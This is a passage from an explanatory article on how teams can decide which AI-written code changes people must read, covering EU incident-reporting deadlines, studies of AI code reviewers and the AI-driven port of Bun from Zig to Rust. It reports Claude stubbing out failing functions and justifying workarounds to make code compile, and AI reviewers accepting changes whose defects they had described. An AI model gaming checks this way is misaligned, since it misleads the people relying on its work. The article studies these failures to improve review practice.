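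The score should separate the tables she missed from those she listed unnecessarily. Suppose she takes 90 minutes to name eight of the nine tables, plus three that the code can't reach. In a real incident, comparing the three extra tables would have wasted six hours. Missing the ninth could have meant that people whose data leaked were never told, which is worse.

Drills can also test whether unread code makes an incident harder to scope. The company can run them on services whose code somebody has read and on services of similar size whose code nobody has read, then compare how long people take and how many tables they miss. If people do equally well on both, the company's permissions and records are making up for the lack of readers, and it can spend its reading time elsewhere.

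### What a company must report, and when

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the security of hardware and software products. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. They apply to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", including products put on the market before those other rules take effect. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes what manufacturers must report.

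Two other EU laws may apply to the same incident. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. NIS2, a directive that member states apply through their own laws, covers the security of important services such as energy, transport and health. The table gives both laws' deadlines as the EU originally adopted them.

| Law and event | First report | Fuller report | Final report |
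|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: a vulnerability that an attacker is exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| CRA: a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
| NIS2: a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
| GDPR: a breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Further details in stages | No fixed date |

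The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the event. Under the GDPR, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Before relying on the table, a company should check whether those changes have become law and look up its own country's version of NIS2.

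Official summaries of the CRA are slightly imprecise. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that the final report on a severe incident is due "within a month", but not when the month begins. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, says that all entities must now report, but according to ENISA, the duty doesn't apply to open-source software stewards, the organisations that support open-source products, until 11 December 2027.

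The ticket company would probably have to report the exposed bank details under the GDPR. The nightly job's deletion of tickets may also be a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental loss of personal data. The CRA would matter if the company also publishes a phone app and the fault affects the app's security. ENISA's definition of an incident doesn't mention an attacker, so a mistake could qualify if it is severe enough.

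The reporting duties in the CRA and NIS2 cover incidents that are capable of causing harm, as well as those that have caused it. To decide whether it has to report, a company therefore has to establish what the affected system could have done, even if the logs show no damage.

The deadlines leave little time to read unfamiliar code. ENISA allows for this by letting the first warning omit some details that the 72-hour notification or the final report must contain. After a day, the ticket company could say that the affected account can open 40 tables and that it is still investigating, then narrow the figure once an engineer has read the code. If it first reports six tables and later has to raise the number to nine, its customers and the regulator will have reason to doubt the new figure.

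Manufacturers file CRA reports on a website run by ENISA and can't yet submit them automatically. ENISA advises companies to register there only when they have something to report. Registering takes a few minutes for anybody who already has an EU Login account with multi-factor authentication, so several people on the on-call rota should create those accounts beforehand. Only the person who started a draft report can see it, so somebody who goes off shift with the 72-hour notification half written needs to hand over the text some other way.

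## Deciding which changes a person must read

The engineer who read the refund service's code saved her colleagues 62 hours of comparing tables. But coding agents have made changes much quicker to write than to read, so most teams have to choose which ones a person reads before merging.

### How much a team can read

Suppose a team merges 120 changes a week, averaging 300 lines each, and a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour. Reading all 36,000 lines would take 90 hours. If eight people each review for six hours a week, the team has 48 hours, enough for 53% of the lines.

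The 400 lines an hour is an assumption. At 200 the team could read only 27%, and at 800 it could read everything. To find its own reading speed, a team should time a few reviews where the reviewer can explain the change afterward, rather than rely on the speeds implied by its review records.

If this team doesn't choose which changes to leave unread, the choice will be left to chance. To cover everything in 48 hours, its reviewers would have to read 750 lines an hour, spending less than five seconds on each. If they read at their usual speed and take changes as they come, 56 changes a week will go unread, possibly including the most dangerous ones.

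*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If the average size grew in proportion to the median, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to read.

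People read less of the code as a result. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. Reviewers may have a fixed amount of time for close reading and approve the extra changes without it.

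He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They called the merge rate "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. They had no data on incidents, and they warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new repositories, which makes it a favourable case.

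Reviewers may be paying less attention to handwritten code too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on those without, though some of the latter probably contained AI-generated code too.

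### The port of Bun

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is the extreme case. In May 2026 its creator had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days, with him supervising about 50 automated workflows. The resulting pull request added more than a million lines, which the eight reviewers above would need a year to read.

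Sumner relied mostly on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could run against the Rust version without translation. They had to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. The Rust compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. At one point it reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, and 64 copies of Claude worked through them. Two more copies reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

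Sumner responded to problems by correcting the instructions instead of the code. When Claude was told to get everything to compile, it began substituting stubs for functions that had errors and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. According to a passage from his post quoted on the forum Tildes, under *rewriting bun in rust*, the team has since completed 11 rounds of AI security review and added round-the-clock fuzzing, which tests a program with many unusual inputs.

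Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story. Outsiders have checked parts of it. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic ships the new version to its customers. Willison (2026) concludes that it is running on millions of devices. In an exchange with the Hacker News user xiphias2, Sumner denied making the tests easier and said that nobody had deleted a test file or removed a check from an existing test. However, *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* reports that the day after the merge, somebody opened an issue saying that the new code failed a check by Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour in Rust programs.

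Liu (2026) objects that no human has read the whole codebase, and that a passing test suite confirms known behaviour on known paths but doesn't show how the program handles errors or heavy load. The second point is true of tests in general, and the compiler and AI reviewers fill only part of that gap.

A translation is also unusually easy to check by machine, because the old program specifies what the new one should do. Claude's reviewers could compare each Rust file with the Zig file it replaced. The ticket company's nightly job had no predecessor, so a reviewer would have had nothing to compare it with. Sumner also kept the old structure, partly so that the team could keep maintaining the program. Bun's developers therefore probably still know roughly where everything is and why, even in files that none of them has opened. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations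 with Claude Code* that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, but those were also migrations of existing programs. They provide little evidence about unread code for a new feature, because nobody has ever understood that code.

### What passing tests leave undecided

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

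Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. In others, the maintainers objected to the style. Users would never notice this, but verbose code can slow down someone diagnosing a fault. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback. METR cautions that more recent models might do better.

Later work on the same benchmark looks only at faults in behaviour. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 19.78% of the 30 best agents' changes that had passed the original tests failed stronger ones written by the SWE-ABS project. This figure isn't directly comparable with METR's gap of a half, because METR's maintainers also judged style and some of the stronger tests demand details that nobody had asked for. Still, a fair number of wrong changes evidently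 pass ordinary tests. The share of changes reverted stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied, where developers had models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6. That is more reassuring, although engineers only revert the faults they notice.

### How well AI reviewers catch faults

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher who argues that teams should write precise specifications before generating code, planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times. He then repeated the experiment with bugs that broke only the conventions of a particular trade. The table gives some of the results.

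| Planted bug | What the reviewer had to know | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| A page of results begins or ends one item out | Ordinary programming | 5 of 5 |
| An insurance premium always assumes a 365-day year | An insurance convention, but the number in the code is a hint | 5 of 5 |
| A staff share pool uses the company's value after an investment, not before | A venture capital convention | 4 of 5 |
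| Interest rates between two dates follow a straight line | A bond market convention, with no hint in the code | 0 of 5 |

Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the reviewer had to know that wasn't in the code. In all five reviews of the interest rate function, Claude raised a different concern and said the code was correct.

A third experiment used four AI reviewers from three model families. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Only Google's Gemini found it, and it did so every time. Claude gave the swapped figures as the official rule. In every run, all four missed a mistake about which medical codes can appear as a patient's main diagnosis.

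These are tiny experiments, and Zietsman designed the bugs to test his own argument. Later models' training data may well cover more about aviation and bond markets, but none will include where the ticket company keeps its paid baskets. Zietsman makes the same point about internal policies in general. He also found a remedy by accident. In his first attempt, the functions' descriptions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the description, and he had to remove the conventions to test Claude without that help. A team can give its AI reviewers a written list of such facts.

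Shen and colleagues used faults that agents had made on their own. In November 2026 they had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

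Whether that is poor depends on whether the 55 were really wrong. An AI model sorted them and judged that for 32, the original request might not require what the failing test checked. The reviewers accepted between 35% and 74% of the remaining 23. The request clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases, and the strongest model, Opus, accepted just one of those at medium or high effort. That fits Zietsman's results, since a reviewer who knows the requirement can check for it, but six cases are very few.

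The reviewers also often noticed a defect and accepted the change anyway. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the comments described the defect. A team that merges automatically on a "pass" ignores those comments. The researchers concluded that no setting was a strong gate. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every change through an AI reviewer, so they had little commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

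### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different faults. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults, independently of each other, 16% get past both. If they miss the same faults, 40% get past both, and the second review catches nothing new.

Figures from Shen and colleagues allow a rough test of how much a second AI reviewer adds. Opus at medium effort failed to stop 26 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku, a much cheaper model, failed to stop 28 at high effort. If their misses had been unrelated, about 13 changes would have got past both, but 21 did. Both models may have struggled with the same difficult changes, or both may have rightly accepted some that failed the strict tests. Either way, the second reviewer stopped fewer extra changes than would be expected from its own score. Asking the same model again adds even less. When Opus reviewed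 20 of the changes a second time, it never changed its verdict.

An AI author and an AI reviewer can share a mistake because they were trained on similar material or because both lack the same information. Using a different company's model may help with shared training, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves, but it doesn't supply missing information. If the agent that wrote the nightly job lacked the information that paid baskets stay in the same table, a reviewer from another company will lack it too unless somebody provides it. Sumner's reviewers worked separately from the copy of Claude that wrote the code and never saw its reasoning. This prevents the author's explanation from influencing a reviewer, but it doesn't remove either cause of shared mistakes.

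Most teams with public code haven't taken the easy step of having a different AI product review the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 had an AI review. In 84% of those, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. People may also have reviewed these pull requests, but the data covered only AI reviewers.

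### The case for less human reading

This evidence doesn't show that a person would do better. Bacchelli and Bird found that human reviews turn up few defects, and even radiologists missed many of the inserted cancers. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so human verdicts vary a lot too. People also tire and grow more lenient after many approvals.

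Machine checks are cheap and run on every change. A review by Opus at high effort cost Shen and colleagues about 12 cents, while a person needs 45 minutes to read 300 lines at the assumed rate. Once written, a test keeps running against every later change, including one in which an agent removes a safeguard that looked unnecessary. Waiting for a person to read a change can also do harm, because if the change repairs a security hole, customers are exposed in the meantime. In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge.

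Results in practice so far also favour relying on AI. Human review at that company fell by 21 percentage points, and its reverts and follow-up fixes showed no sign of trouble. The rewrite of Bun went into a product that many people run every day. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners who conclude that teams can replace human review entirely with AI reviewers, or with the agent checking its own work. This is reasonable for a program with thorough tests and an easy way to restore the previous version. For such a program, an hour an engineer spends improving the tests may well prevent more faults than an hour spent reading changes.

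Even if machine checks found every fault in the code, the company would still have incidents, because suppliers fail, staff enter wrong settings and attackers steal passwords. Somebody would then have to work out what the system can do, and automated checks don't teach anyone that. AI explanations help, but somebody still has to recognise the wrong ones.

The people who submit generated code often can't fill this gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 67.5% of pull requests written by people together with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, so a change can go in without review by anyone who knows that part of the system.

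### A rule for dividing the reading

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests can go in without a human review, but they don't specify which ones. Reading a change may catch faults, and it also leaves someone who knows the code. People should therefore read the changes where a fault would do lasting harm or where responders would be stuck without an explanation. A team can sort its changes by asking what each could damage, whether it could undo that damage, and whether responders would have to explain the code to restore service.

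| Class | Which changes | Treatment | At the ticket company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting harm | The change could do serious damage that the team can't undo | Both a reading and machine checks with staged release | The nightly deletion job, refunds, database permissions |
| Needs explaining | The team could repair the damage, but only if somebody understood the code | A reading | Price calculation, seat allocation |
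| Easy to undo | The damage is slight, or stops when the team restores the previous version | Machine checks with staged release | Page layout, search filters, internal reports |

Every change still goes through the ordinary automated tests. A staged release, to a few machines or customers first, is a poor safeguard for price calculation, because a small error in the booking fees might go unnoticed until somebody does the monthly accounts. The equivalent of a staged release for the nightly job would be to run it for a week listing the baskets it would delete, without deleting any.

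Software can do most of the sorting, based on the files a change touches, the permissions the code runs with, and any commands that delete data or send it elsewhere. It should ignore the agent's description of the change, because an agent that misunderstood the task will also describe the change wrongly. A developer can move a change into a stricter class but needs a colleague's agreement to move it into a less strict one. Tests belong in the same class as the code they check, so that somebody reads the nightly job's tests too.

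The reader should be someone who might be called when the code fails and who did not instruct the agent. A team that uses a comprehension gate should apply it to the two classes of change that a person reads. For the machine checks, the team should use an AI reviewer from a different company than the agent that wrote the code, give it the written list of facts about the business, and have a person look at any change it approved despite describing a serious fault in it.

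### Running the team's week through the rule

Suppose the team sorts its 120 changes and finds that 18 could do lasting harm, 36 would need explaining and 66 are easy to undo. The table gives the reading time if every change has 300 lines, first with all of them read at 400 lines an hour, and then with the 18 that could do lasting harm read at 200.

| Class | Changes | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours with slower reading of the most dangerous |
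|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting harm | 18 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Needs explaining | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Easy to undo | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 40.5 | 54 |

At the faster speed, the team can read everything the rule requires and have 7.5 of its 48 hours left. Even if it spends that time reading more changes, it reads only 64, or 53% of the total, but it has chosen which ones to read. If it had picked 64 at random, it would have missed about eight of the 18 changes that could do lasting harm.

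The spare hours are best spent reading ten of the 66 other changes each week, chosen at random. Reading them shows whether the sorting works and whether the machine checks let serious faults through. If the team reads 130 of these changes in a quarter and finds no serious fault, then probably fewer than about 2.3% of them overall have one, as long as the readers don't miss any.

If the dangerous changes need slower reading, the team is six hours short. Making some of them less dangerous is better than letting a few through unread, because that would break the rule when people are busiest. If the deletion jobs only marked records as deleted and kept them for a month, the team could undo a mistake. Moving eight of the 18 changes into the middle class this way would save the six hours, but leave no time for the random sample. Narrower permissions would also make changes less dangerous.

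The team can't keep following this rule if its output keeps growing. If it doubled its output, as the developers in He and colleagues' study did, somebody would have to read 108 changes a week, which takes at least 81 hours. In the 48 hours it has, the team could read at most 59% of them. It would have to find more readers, reduce the damage that more of its code can do, or hold changes back until somebody has read them. Holding changes back gives up some of the speed the company bought the agents for, and managers should make that choice openly.

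No study covered here has tested a rule like this one. The sorting is probably its weakest point, because a change to a page layout can turn out to send customers' names to an advertising company.

### Senior sign-off, rotation and smaller changes

Companies that worry about generated code often choose a simpler policy, such as requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Amazon reportedly did this, though it denies it. Experienced engineers know more of the system, and the rule makes it clear who is responsible. But if two of the team's eight reviewers are senior, they have 12 hours a week between them, or six minutes for each of the 120 changes. At 300 lines a change, they would have to read 3,000 lines an hour, so they would approve most changes without properly reviewing them. Only two people would know the changes, and both may be on holiday when something breaks.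 The policy works better if it covers only the 18 changes that could do lasting harm, because each would get 40 minutes.

Rotating reviewers has the opposite aim, to spread knowledge so that more people can help in an incident. It also makes it harder for two colleagues to approve each other's changes without checking them properly. It fails when the rotation is too wide. If eight people take turns on 54 changes a week across 20 services, each of them reviews a change to a given service about once every three weeks, which is too rarely to learn its files and catch the subtler faults. If the team instead formed four pairs, each responsible for five services, everyone would review a change to each of their services more than once a week, and two people would know each service.

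Smaller changes are easier to review. Earlier research cited by Agarwal and colleagues links a change's size, and the number of files it touches, to the load on reviewers and the faults they find. When a small release fails, responders also have less code to search for the cause. But splitting changes doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. The team's 36,000 lines still take 90 hours to read if they arrive as 360 changes of 100 lines. If a reviewer also needs five minutes to learn each change's purpose, the extra 240 changes add 20 hours.

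Splitting a change can also hide a fault. An agent could deliver the nightly job as three pull requests: one that finds baskets nobody has touched for thirty days, one that deletes the baskets it is given, and one that runs both every night. Three reviewers could each approve a piece that does what its description says, and nobody would ask whether the list includes paid baskets. If a change could do lasting harm, one person should read all of it. To save reading time, the team has to ask its agents for less code, for example by having them reuse a function that somebody on the team already understands.
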